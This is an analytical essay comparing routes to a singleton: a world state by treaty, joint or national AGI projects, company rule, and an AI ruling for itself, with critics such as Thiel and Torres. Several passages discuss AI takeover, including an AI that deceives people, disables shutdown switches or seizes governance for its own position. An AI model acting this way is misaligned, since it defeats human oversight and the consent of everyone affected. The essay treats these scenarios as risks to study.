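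### Why a world state might be inevitable

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, follows Max Weber in defining a state as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. A world state would hold that monopoly over the whole planet. To form one, states would have to stop seeing each other as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about the use of force. They could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics, and even their own armies, as long as a common authority could command them. Wendt thinks the European Union is not far from meeting these conditions in its region, and that a completed, global version of it would be a world state.

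Part of his argument, taken from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, concerns weapons. Gunpowder and artillery helped the monarchs of late medieval Europe defeat feudal lords and build larger states. For centuries those states could protect their inhabitants, but a nuclear missile can cross any border and destroy a country in a single strike. If security now requires a global authority, states have a reason to create one. That reason grows stronger as states that distrust each other compete to develop better weapons.

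Wendt does not think weapons alone would lead states to form a world government. Nuclear powers can deter each other, so they may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. His other reason is a problem with Thomas Hobbes's argument that people should obey a state because life without one is so dangerous. This is a good reason to obey an existing state, but it doesn't explain how people who distrust each other could set one up, since whoever disarms first would be defenceless against the rest.

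What fills the gap, in Wendt's view, is a desire for recognition. People and groups want others to treat them as equals with rights, and they fight when others refuse. A sovereign state can always refuse this to foreigners, and may kill them in a war without answering to them. Wendt expects the struggle over recognition to push the world through five stages:

1. States recognize no rights in each other and may conquer whomever they can.
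2. They accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help the victim if one of them turns aggressive.
4. They promise to defend each other, but any of them can withdraw and rearm.
5. A world state enforces the promise.

Each stage has a danger that only the next stage removes. The world can slip back to an earlier stage, but Wendt thinks it would not stay there. He argues that if the Axis had won the Second World War, the conquered peoples would either have revolted and restored separate states or have gained recognition as equals, turning the empire into a world state.

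Wendt calls the last step the most difficult in his argument. Great powers can already protect themselves and treat weaker countries as they like, so they have little to gain from a world state. He replies that destructive weapons will spread to small states and armed groups, and that weaker countries will combine into new great powers, which would make staying outside a world state more dangerous than joining it.

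Wendt's historical evidence is the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. There are now about 200. Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 years, or by about 2103, though he says nothing in his theory depends on the date. Twelve years later, he gave a talk on why he still thought a world state was inevitable (Wendt 2015).

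Such a world state would be a singleton, because it could stop its members from leaving and nobody could overrule it on the use of force. The fourth stage, however peaceful, would not be a singleton, because each member could still withdraw.

### Why states might never agree

Wendt belongs to the constructivist school, which holds that ideas and choices shape world politics as much as material forces do. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) argues from this premise that if people have real choices, a world state is possible but not inevitable.

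The theory is also very hard to test. Wendt treats the break-up of empires as a step towards a world state, because peoples who have won recognition can later join a larger union freely. That may be true, but if both mergers and break-ups count in favour of the theory, it is hard to imagine what would count against it. Most of the fall from 600,000 to 200 that Carneiro describes came from strong communities absorbing weak ones. Going from 200 to one would require nuclear powers to absorb each other or agree to be ruled by somebody else.

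The League of Nations, founded in 1920, shows how collective security fails when states value their independence more. The United States never joined. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League after it condemned the occupation. When Italy attacked Ethiopia in 1935, the members imposed sanctions but exempted oil, which Italy needed most, because Britain and France didn't want to drive Mussolini towards Germany.

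The United Nations has lasted much longer, but it has never had the forces its founders planned. Members were meant to place troops permanently at the Security Council's disposal, and no country has ever signed the necessary agreement. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. The European Union is still the most promising case for Wendt. Its members have given up real powers over trade and, in many cases, their currencies, but they have kept control of their armies, and Britain left in 2020.

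This record suggests that the treaty route is slow and that one or two powerful countries can block it. Another catastrophe might still persuade governments to accept much more than they have so far.

Wendt's argument has another weakness, which he could hardly have foreseen in 2003. He expects the subjects of any world empire that denies them recognition to break away eventually. A ruler whose soldiers and police were obedient machines might prevent that for ever. Conquest could then produce a stable world state without recognition, and the pressure towards a fair one would stop.

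### Caplan's five percent

The best-known estimate of the chance of a bad world government comes from *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years, a figure he repeated in a post on Econlib (2008). He admitted that the question involves a great deal of guesswork.

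He starts from the fact that totalitarian governments have not lasted long so far. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he attributes this to the problem of succession. When a dictator dies, the regime survives only if the next leaders are equally committed. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, had travelled in Western Europe before he led the Soviet Union.

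A world government would have no freer countries beside it. Caplan concludes, "Politically, the great danger is movement in the direction of world government." He also sees a technological danger in anything that helps solve the problem of succession. AI would fit that description well, because an AI that ruled for itself would not grow old, and an obedient one could keep carrying out a dictator's instructions after the dictator died.

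The 5 percent figure can't serve as an estimate of the treaty route. It covers only totalitarian governments that last for a thousand years, so it leaves out democratic world governments and tyrannies that fall sooner. It also doesn't separate governments formed by treaty from those formed by conquest or technology. If the risk were the same in every century, the figure would come to about half a percent per century.

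80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* comes to a similar view without giving a number. It says a permanent totalitarian regime isn't particularly likely, because the regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and other countries. But it also raises Caplan's concern that institutions set up to control dangerous technologies could centralize power, and that totalitarians could then capture them.

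### Building superintelligence together

States might also combine the two routes by agreeing to build or govern superintelligence jointly. They would need to agree on much less than a world constitution, and the AI might give their project powers that no treaty organization has had.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that collaboration would give developers less reason to rush and more time for safety work, and make conflict less likely. He wanted developers to accept early that superintelligence should be built only for the benefit of all humanity. A company could promise, for example, to share any profits above some enormous sum. Such a promise costs little while nobody expects to earn that much.

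More recently, Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposed spreading ownership through the stock market. In one version, the United States hosts a single company, "AGI Corp", and people and governments worldwide buy shares in it. Even rivals such as China could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and countries might have to accept rules on responsible AI before their citizens could buy these high-vote shares. The American government would regulate the company and could block the release of a dangerous product, but would promise not to nationalize the company.

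The model relies on people's wish to protect their own property. If politicians and wealthy families in many countries held shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. Foreign investors would get a share of the profits without having to build a competing AI or sabotage the American one. As further protection, the company could put data centres in several countries and fit them with remote switches that an agreed number of governments could use together to turn them off.

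Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than a national project. A project owned by the United States would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. It would be about 0.96 for an American project in which every citizen had an equal stake, and he estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide today. Ownership through the stock market would therefore be slightly less unequal, but both figures are very high, and the richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth.

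In a preamble to the paper, Bostrom describes open global investment as "basically the status quo", since people can already buy shares in some of the companies that develop AI. This makes it much easier to start than a treaty organization. He sees it as a way to get through the period before full superintelligence and leaves what follows to later decisions.

Another model is Intelsat, the organization that built a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States dominated it when it began in 1964 under a temporary agreement, but other countries later gained influence. Votes depended largely on how much each member had invested and how much it used the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (March 2025) treats Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat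 is also a warning that rivals may build their own system, as the Soviet Union and its allies did with Intersputnik.

William MacAskill outlines a version for AI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note he describes as work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and then superintelligence, and would ban anyone else in their territory from training the most advanced models. Other countries could join. Those that stayed out but stopped their own frontier training would receive shares, cheap access to AI and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty.

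The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. The other eight founders would have 15 percent between them, and later members the rest. Decisions about the AI's goals or its release would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so they would always require the United States and at least five other founders. To stop the United States from taking over, all the founders would have switches that could shut down the data centres. Each would also hold part of the encrypted model, and the project could decrypt it only if two thirds of the founders agreed.

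MacAskill gives the United States this much power because he doubts it would join otherwise. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A temporary agreement is easier to negotiate, but by the time it expired, the project might be so powerful that whoever controlled it could refuse to renegotiate.

### Which of these would be singletons

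None of these projects would be a singleton when it opened. Having many shareholders would not make a company a singleton, and the members of a joint laboratory would still have their own armies and governments.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains how this could change. Whoever runs the first AGI project has to decide what the AI should aim for and whom it should obey, and the simplest answer is the project's own governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the board may end up with a decisive strategic advantage, and it would be up to the board whether to give this power away.

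Whether an Intelsat for AI became a singleton would depend mainly on China. The only penalty MacAskill proposes for countries that refuse to stop their own frontier training is losing access to AI-related trade. A country with a strong AI industry might accept that penalty and keep training, which would leave at least two powers. If China joined or fell too far behind to catch up, the project could meet both of Bostrom's conditions for a singleton. Its members would share control at first, which is why MacAskill and Hadshar prefer several governments to one. The shut-down switches would protect the smaller members only as long as the AI, or the country hosting most of it, could not disable them.

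Open global investment with several competing companies would leave the world multipolar. The outcome with only one company is harder to classify. Bostrom hopes the company and the American government could each block the other, but they might not remain equally strong. If the company gained a decisive advantage, the singleton would be the government if it could still shut the company down, and the company's controlling shareholders if it could not. Small investors abroad would have a say only if someone could still enforce company law.

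Bostrom is sceptical about a truly global project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies, and governments could keep competing with it unless they also agreed to ban their own projects. He calls the prospect of the United States, China and others closing their national projects in favour of a joint one "quite remote".

### Diplomacy in November 2026

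Governments are negotiating over something far more modest than a world state. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by urging governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), governments could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

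The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on minimum standards for the most advanced AI and common ways to verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He wanted to build on two existing UN bodies, neither of which can inspect a data centre or punish anyone. One is a scientific panel meant to give every country the same evidence. It had warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July.

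Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, President Macron had hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, a rapid alert system for serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also promised to be able to shut down the models they controlled. They would support independent testing only "where appropriate", and national authorities would set the safety standards.

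Sources differ on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists, but Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, the two countries that lead in computing power, though the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The American companies that signed partly make up for the absence of these governments, but the US government could overrule them.

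Even if every country fully accepted both proposals, they would not create a singleton, because no new authority could tax anyone, command an army or overrule a great power. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces a text stating that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Such agreements could still affect which singleton forms, if any. Shared testing might catch a misaligned AI, and incident reports might alert governments to a project that was pulling ahead.

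They could also grow into something stronger, but probably not quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, opened almost twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima. It inspects nuclear material in many countries, yet several states have built nuclear weapons since it opened.

### The routes compared

| Route | Whose consent it needs | How fast it could happen | What could block it | What evidence exists |
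|---|---|---|---|---|
| World state by treaty | All the great powers | Probably decades; Wendt guesses by about 2103 | One nuclear power that refuses | States have merged over 3,000 years, but the League and the UN never controlled armed force |
| Joint AI project | The United States, its chip-making allies and, for a full monopoly, China | Years of negotiation, then as fast as the takeoff | An American refusal or a rival project | Intelsat worked but had a rival; no such AI project exists |
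| One state's AI | The state's leaders and the people who run the AI | Possibly months or years after AI takes over AI research | Nuclear deterrence, theft or sabotage | The United States has a large lead in computing power; no state has ever ruled the world |
| One company's AI | A few insiders | About the same | Confiscation by its own government | Washington restricted Anthropic's models within days in June 2026 |
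| An AI acting for itself | Nobody, though it may need to deceive people | Possibly days to years | Successful alignment, early detection or other strong AIs | No precedent; arguments about motives and capabilities |

The largest difference between the treaty and AI routes is that a treaty needs the consent of every great power, while a takeover succeeds if the others cannot stop it. This makes the AI routes faster and harder to block politically, but it doesn't make them likely, because they depend on technology that may not arrive or may not give anyone enough of a lead. The treaty route can be judged by states' long record of failing to form a world government, but there is no record of what happens when somebody builds superintelligence.

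MacAskill and Hadshar come close to saying that AI is the most likely route to a singleton. They write that the first project to build AGI might become "a de facto world government", and that the possibility is "worth taking pretty seriously". They don't compare its probability with that of a world government formed by treaty. They rank the AI projects, and consider a private company the least likely to succeed because its own government could step in. The estimate by nonplus ranks company leaders low for the same reason, but it doesn't cover treaties either. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, but gives no separate probabilities for the ways one could form.

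### An example with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows what someone has to believe to rank AI first. Suppose the question is which route will produce the first singleton by the end of this century, and take these figures, all of them invented:

- The probability that somebody builds superintelligence is 0.8.
- If so, the probability that one project or AI gains a decisive strategic advantage is *a*.
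- If that happens, the probability that the holder uses the advantage and keeps it is 0.5.
- The probability of a world state by treaty is 0.02.

The probability of a singleton through AI is then

0.8 × *a* × 0.5 = 0.4*a*

The AI route is more likely than the treaty, which has a probability of 0.02, whenever *a*, the chance of a decisive advantage arising, is above 0.05. If *a* were 0.3, the lowest figure that Daniel Kokotajlo gave in 2019, the AI route would have a probability of 0.12, six times that of the treaty. If *a* were 0.02, the AI route would have a probability of 0.008, less than half that of the treaty.

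The chance of a decisive advantage, *a*, matters most because people disagree about it far more than about the other two AI figures, and halving any of the three halves the result. People who expect a fast takeoff inside one company's data centres might put *a* above one half. Someone who agrees with James Fearon that nuclear deterrence will survive AI, and who expects rivals to keep up by copying and theft, might put it at 1 or 2 percent. The same person would probably also lower the 0.5, because deterrence and theft make an advantage harder to keep. If that figure fell to 0.1, *a* would have to be above 0.25 for AI to be the most likely route.

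The probability of a treaty could also change the ranking. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.02, *a* would again have to be above 0.25 for AI to rank first. If it were more than 0.4, AI could not rank first even if a decisive advantage were certain. Wendt might well choose a figure that high for the long run. But his process needs time, and a singleton formed through AI in the 2030s would preempt its later stages.

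The ranking also depends on how one counts a joint AI project. Suppose that *a* is 0.3 and that a third of the resulting 0.12, or 0.04, comes from projects that several governments run together. If that share counts as agreement, the total for agreement rises to 0.06, while the total for rule by a single state, a company or an AI falls to 0.08. A modest change in any of the invented figures could then reverse the ranking.

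## Do critics who fear world government overlook rule by an AI or a company?

Some of Bostrom's critics treat him as an advocate of world government, but a treaty between states is only one way a singleton could form, and it may not be the most likely. Two of the most prominent critics, the investor Peter Thiel and the philosopher Émile Torres, are nearly opposite in their politics. Thiel fears a world state that would hold back technology. Torres first objected to worldwide surveillance and has since criticized the companies trying to build superintelligence. The objection that critics overlook rule by an AI or a company therefore applies much more to Thiel than to Torres.

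Both mainly criticize Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), rather than the idea of a singleton. The paper discusses surveillance and global governance as protection against dangerous inventions.

### What Thiel and Torres object to

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir. In September 2025 he gave four lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, whose rise marks the start of the end times in Christian prophecy. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes him as saying that in this century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who "argue for world government to stop science".

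Much of Thiel's argument works without the theology. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he discussed two novels from the early 1900s in which the Antichrist takes over the world, though neither explains why people submit to him. Thiel thinks the invention of nuclear weapons supplied an explanation, because people frightened enough of Armageddon will accept a world state that promises "peace and safety". In his view, that state would be like East Germany with no escape. Taxes would be high because nobody could move somewhere cheaper, and no outside power could check the government. To control AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

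Thiel accepts that nuclear war, pandemics and AI are dangerous. He says people should worry about both Armageddon and the world state, but much more about the world state because nobody else does. That neglect may be a good reason to give it more attention, but it doesn't show that a world state is the more likely disaster.

In *A Harmful Idea*, a post on LessWrong, Torres objects to surveillance, saying readers might be horrified by the paper's "apparent endorsement of mass global, invasive surveillance". The post is part of a wider attack on longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres fears that someone who took Bostrom's version seriously could use it to justify a nuclear first strike or a global surveillance system for the sake of people who might live millions of years from now.

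Readers took the paper this way from early on. The Next Web (2019) summarised the paper's proposals as stopping Google, getting everyone to agree on morals, creating a surveillance state and establishing "a one-world government", but added that Bostrom was not endorsing the view as correct.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it can't put a ball back.

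His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. Governments could have banned glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Eventually extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have started destroying cities.

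The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
2. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are involved.
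3. People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

He uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Easy bombs are only one kind of vulnerability. A new weapon might give a large advantage to whichever state strikes first. Millions of people might each benefit from doing something that is disastrous in total, as with a much worse version of global warming. Or a technology might cause a catastrophe nobody intended. In a note, Bostrom cites a race to superintelligence as a real-world case where states or companies have a strong incentive to do something dangerous. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor.

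Bostrom considers several responses. He calls a general halt to technological research a "non-starter", though he would slow down the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would not help much either. Suppose a new weapon might need anywhere from one to 10,000 willing users to devastate civilization, and each tenfold step in this range is equally likely. Halving the number of willing people reduces it by only 0.3 of a tenfold step (the base-10 logarithm of 2). The range has four steps, so this lowers the probability of devastation by about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom's own rough estimate is a reduction of 5 or 10 percent.

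That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The police would have to stop all of them in advance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to "freedom officers" in "patriot monitoring stations". He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 percent of world output.

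Policing would fail if even one country refused, so a global authority would need the power to compel every country. It would also have to stop states from using weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. It could do this by ordering states to dismantle those weapons and sending in inspectors, or by keeping its own arsenal.

### Whether Bostrom recommends it

Thiel gets the purpose of these controls backwards. Bostrom writes that with both kinds in place, it would be "safe to continue scientific and technological development" even in a vulnerable world. Thiel also told the Hoover Institution that Bostrom's solution would force people not to hold too diverse a set of views, but Bostrom's paper gives changing people's motives only a minor role. Thiel's accusation fits Yudkowsky better. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an international ban on large AI training runs,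 with air strikes on data centres that broke it, though even this would stop only one line of research.

Torres's reading is closer to the paper. Avital Balwit, who worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom then ran, replied that Torres judges statements from academic philosophy as if they were direct policy advice, and that nobody treats other philosophers this way. She also pointed out that longtermists count a permanent totalitarian regime, kept in place by surveillance, among the catastrophes they want to prevent. But she cut a section on surveillance from her reply to save space, so she never answered this charge in detail.

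Torres replied that the criticism was aimed at the view Bostrom had set out, whether or not he believed it. Torres also argued that the study of existential risk is partly activism and has already influenced people as powerful as Elon Musk. Torres added that Balwit was defending her boss. Her job is a reason to check her quotations, but it doesn't make her wrong.

Torres has the stronger argument about the comparison with trolleys. Bostrom published the paper in the journal *Global Policy*, under a list of "policy implications". One of these is that civilization would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill millions. In some cases, the surveillance would need to be in place before the technology exists. The statement is conditional, but its intended readers were policymakers.

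Bostrom does not, however, endorse stronger surveillance or global governance. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says he has given only one reason for such measures, which other reasons might outweigh, and that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He also lists dangers that Thiel and Torres would recognise. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end.

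Bostrom comes closest to a recommendation when he discusses timing. A surveillance system would take years to build, but the warning before it was needed might last only hours or days. One answer would be to build it early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a tyrant would only have to turn on, but he thinks the risk might be worth taking. He suggests dividing control among several independent parties, who would all have to give permission before the system could operate.

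Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* argues that longtermism does not require such a policy. This is true, since someone can care about the distant future and still think the surveillance system would do more harm than the inventions would. But the argument is a better defense of longtermism than of the paper.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* raises the more damaging objection that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. Bostrom describes a government that could prevent catastrophes, but gives no mechanism to ensure that it would want to. If a religious group or a small oligarchy captured the government, it could let billions of people die and still benefit. Such a government would also have a reason to look for black-ball technologies itself, because terrible weapons would help it stay in power. Anyone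 who hopes that a powerful AI will rule well faces the same problem, because ability doesn't ensure good intentions in either case.

### What Thiel leaves out

Thiel sorts the dangers into Armageddon and the Antichrist, and puts AI under Armageddon with nuclear weapons and pandemics. He told the Hoover Institution that even under a world government, "somehow the AI still goes mad" and destroys everything. This classification omits an AI that takes over and keeps order, and a company that rules through an obedient AI. Either would have the unchecked power he fears without having to frighten anyone into signing a treaty.

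His remedies also address the treaty route. He wants hard bargaining over trade agreements and no world body that replaces nation states. He also wants technology to keep advancing, because he expects a society without growth to become nastier and more autocratic. None of this would stop a company from gaining a decisive lead in AI, and rapid development with little oversight might help one do so.

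Thiel has since given the regulator an even more central role. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* on an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in the religious magazine *First Things*. Thiel and Wolfe picture the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who appeals to existential risk to justify sweeping powers. In their account, climate activists and AI safety researchers unknowingly help him when they campaign for worldwide treaties or a pause in AI development.

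Lichtenberg objects that this describes everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's own businesses. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to scrutinize the argument, but a regulator could be dangerous even if Thiel profited from saying so. The essay's effect on debate is more serious, because nobody can discuss in good faith whether an AI law is well designed if supporting it means serving the Antichrist. Reason also notes that the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use the surveillance technology of Palantir, which Thiel co-founded.

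Thiel does see that a single state could end up ruling everyone. In the lectures, he called the United States the natural candidate both for the Antichrist and for the *katechon*, the power that holds the Antichrist back. He described it as "ground zero of the one-world state" and of the resistance to it. His examples are tax treaties, sanctions and the messaging system banks use for international payments, which make it hard to hide money from the American government anywhere. These extend American power over other countries without any world constitution. If the United States also had the best AI, it could do the same with much stronger tools.

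He could have found this route in the paper he attacks. Bostrom writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose safety measures on everybody else in a dire emergency. That superpower would not necessarily use only legitimate means, so a critic worried about unchecked power has more reason to fear it than the United Nations.

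### Critics who do see the companies

Torres now writes about AI companies more harshly than about Bostrom's surveillance state. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 Truthdig essay, Torres says these companies are imposing "a form of tyranny" by building, without asking the public, something they themselves call dangerous. Torres argues that whoever controlled superintelligence could entrench their power permanently. That would be rule by a company or its owners, so Torres is very unlikely to have overlooked the possibility.

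One of the essay's best examples comes from Sam Altman, who told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. No such board exists. OpenAI's board consists mostly of current and former executives, along with a retired general and a computer scientist.

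Torres is less convincing on what the public would choose. The essay cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Torres concludes that voters would probably end the whole project. But the respondents did not say they wanted to ban AI, and many people worry about things they would not vote to abolish. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on how people would vote, because the companies never held a vote.

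A more radical criticism is that talk of superintelligence is itself a way to gain power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, 2025), O'Sullivan points out that the loudest warnings come from people building the technology. The warnings make them look like indispensable guardians who need huge investment, little regulation and the authority to decide for everyone. He writes, "The speculative tyranny of superintelligence obscures the actual tyranny of surveillance capitalism." Governments set up task forces on future catastrophes while software tracks warehouse workers' movements and the police use facial recognition on protesters.

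Thiel and O'Sullivan both think that someone who promises to save the world from catastrophe can get powers that nobody would otherwise grant. Thiel expects regulators to do this, while O'Sullivan says that companies already do. Both could be right, since a government and a company could use the same emergency to justify a joint project.

O'Sullivan's argument is weaker when he treats superintelligence mainly as a story. A prediction can be true even if companies profit from it, and AI has advanced quickly since he wrote. His examples also matter for the future he would rather not discuss, because a ruler with superintelligent AI would probably start with the cameras, databases and workplace monitoring that exist now. Limiting them would therefore be useful whether or not superintelligence is near. He would also support international limits on the most dangerous AI research, which would require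 some global governance.

In a related complaint, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that one approach, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, dominates the study of existential risk. They call this approach undemocratic because most people don't share its values and because it serves the interests of elites who are adding to the danger.

Some people who think about world government already expect AI to create one. CWPS (2025), a blog on the subject, predicts that AI will probably decide to set one up, partly to make the world more stable and partly to strengthen its own position. The blog calls this nearly inevitable. That is far too confident, because it assumes that AI will be able to take control and will want something like a government.

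### Which objections apply to which ruler

The usual objections to world government are that nobody could leave it, it would have no rivals to learn from, it would watch everyone, it might last forever, and people might never have agreed to it. Each objection also applies to at least some of the rulers that AI could produce, and several apply more strongly.

| Objection | An AI acting for itself | A company | One state |
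|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | Full force | Strong: people could change countries but not escape the company's power | Full force |
| No rival to learn from | Weak for knowledge, full force for goals | Strong | Strong |
| Surveillance | Very strong: it needs no human watchers | Strong: its products already handle people's data | Very strong: it also has police and courts |
| Lock-in | Very strong: it needs no successor | Strong if its AI stays obedient | Strong if AI replaces soldiers and officials |
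| Lack of consent | Full force, unless people chose it | Full force | Partial in a democracy, full force elsewhere |

Thiel's worry that people could not move to escape high taxes applies to some rulers more than others. If a company held supreme power but left national governments in place, those governments could still compete for residents by lowering taxes. A Californian unhappy with taxes could still move to Texas, though moving would not help anyone whose complaint was with the company.

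A world government without rivals might not find out that its policies were failing. A superintelligent AI would be less likely to have this problem. Bostrom suggests that such an AI could increase diversity within its domain, for example with algorithms that imitate evolution, if that helped it achieve its goals. But if the AI had the wrong goals, better information would only help it pursue them, and the example of a neighbouring country that treated people well would give it no reason to change them.

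AI makes the most difference in surveillance. Even the High-tech Panopticon relies on human officers to review recordings and decide what to do, and they could leak information or refuse to act. An AI that did their work would remove this weakness, and it could watch everyone closely instead of only the people it flagged. It might also intrude less than a human police force, for example if it could detect a dangerous laboratory from a few purchases. Whether surveillance became more or less intrusive would depend on what the AI's ruler wanted.

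The most striking difference is consent. A world government formed by treaty would at least have the agreement of the governments that signed, though some might be dictatorships. A democracy that came to dominate through AI would have asked only its own voters, and a company would not have asked even its customers.

Some complaints about world government apply less well to an AI or a company. Thiel also told the Hoover Institution that a world state would be the largest crowd in history, with all the madness of crowds. A company run by five people would have the opposite problem. His other maxim, that absolute power corrupts absolutely, applies well to those five people, but an AI might have the wrong goals from the start.

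An AI ruler would also raise a problem that no human government has raised. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Members of a parliament can question a finance minister because they can follow a budget. They might not be able to follow a superintelligence's reasons at all, so they could not hold it to account or tell whether it was deceiving them.

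The critics' objections give them at least as much reason to fear rule through AI as rule by treaty. A treaty organization made up of human officials could do great harm, but it would be easier to obstruct, and its members could debate it before it existed.

### Preventing AI rule may require a world authority

Anyone who accepts this faces the problem of preventing rule through AI without creating the authority that Thiel fears. Bostrom touched on this problem in a parenthesis in his 2005 note, remarking that a singleton created in advance could have shared the benefits more equally than one formed by whoever won a race for superintelligence.

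He doesn't develop the point, but the reasoning is the same as for adopting safeguards against coups early. Once somebody has won, they have little reason to share, and the others have nothing to bargain with. Only an authority that could stop every serious project, including those of the great powers, could prevent an outright win.

Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work. In the vulnerable world paper, Bostrom points out that the Cold War superpowers agreed that nuclear war was a real danger and would have saved trillions of dollars by disarming, but after decades of effort they managed only limited disarmament. A race to superintelligence could leave much less time, and the danger would be easier to deny.

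This doesn't mean the authority would have to watch everybody. The bombs in Bostrom's example would require universal surveillance because anyone could make one, but at present only a few companies and states can train the most advanced AI. They need large data centres and chips from a small number of manufacturers, so inspectors could concentrate on those. Thiel's claim about monitoring every keystroke is an exaggeration for now.

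It could become more accurate with time. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips to train today and better methods halve this number every year (both figures are invented). After ten years about 100 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to search ordinary offices. An authority that began by inspecting a few dozen data centres would then have to extend its surveillance enormously or admit that it could no longer do its job. Its best hope would be that somebody had developed a good defence in the meantime.

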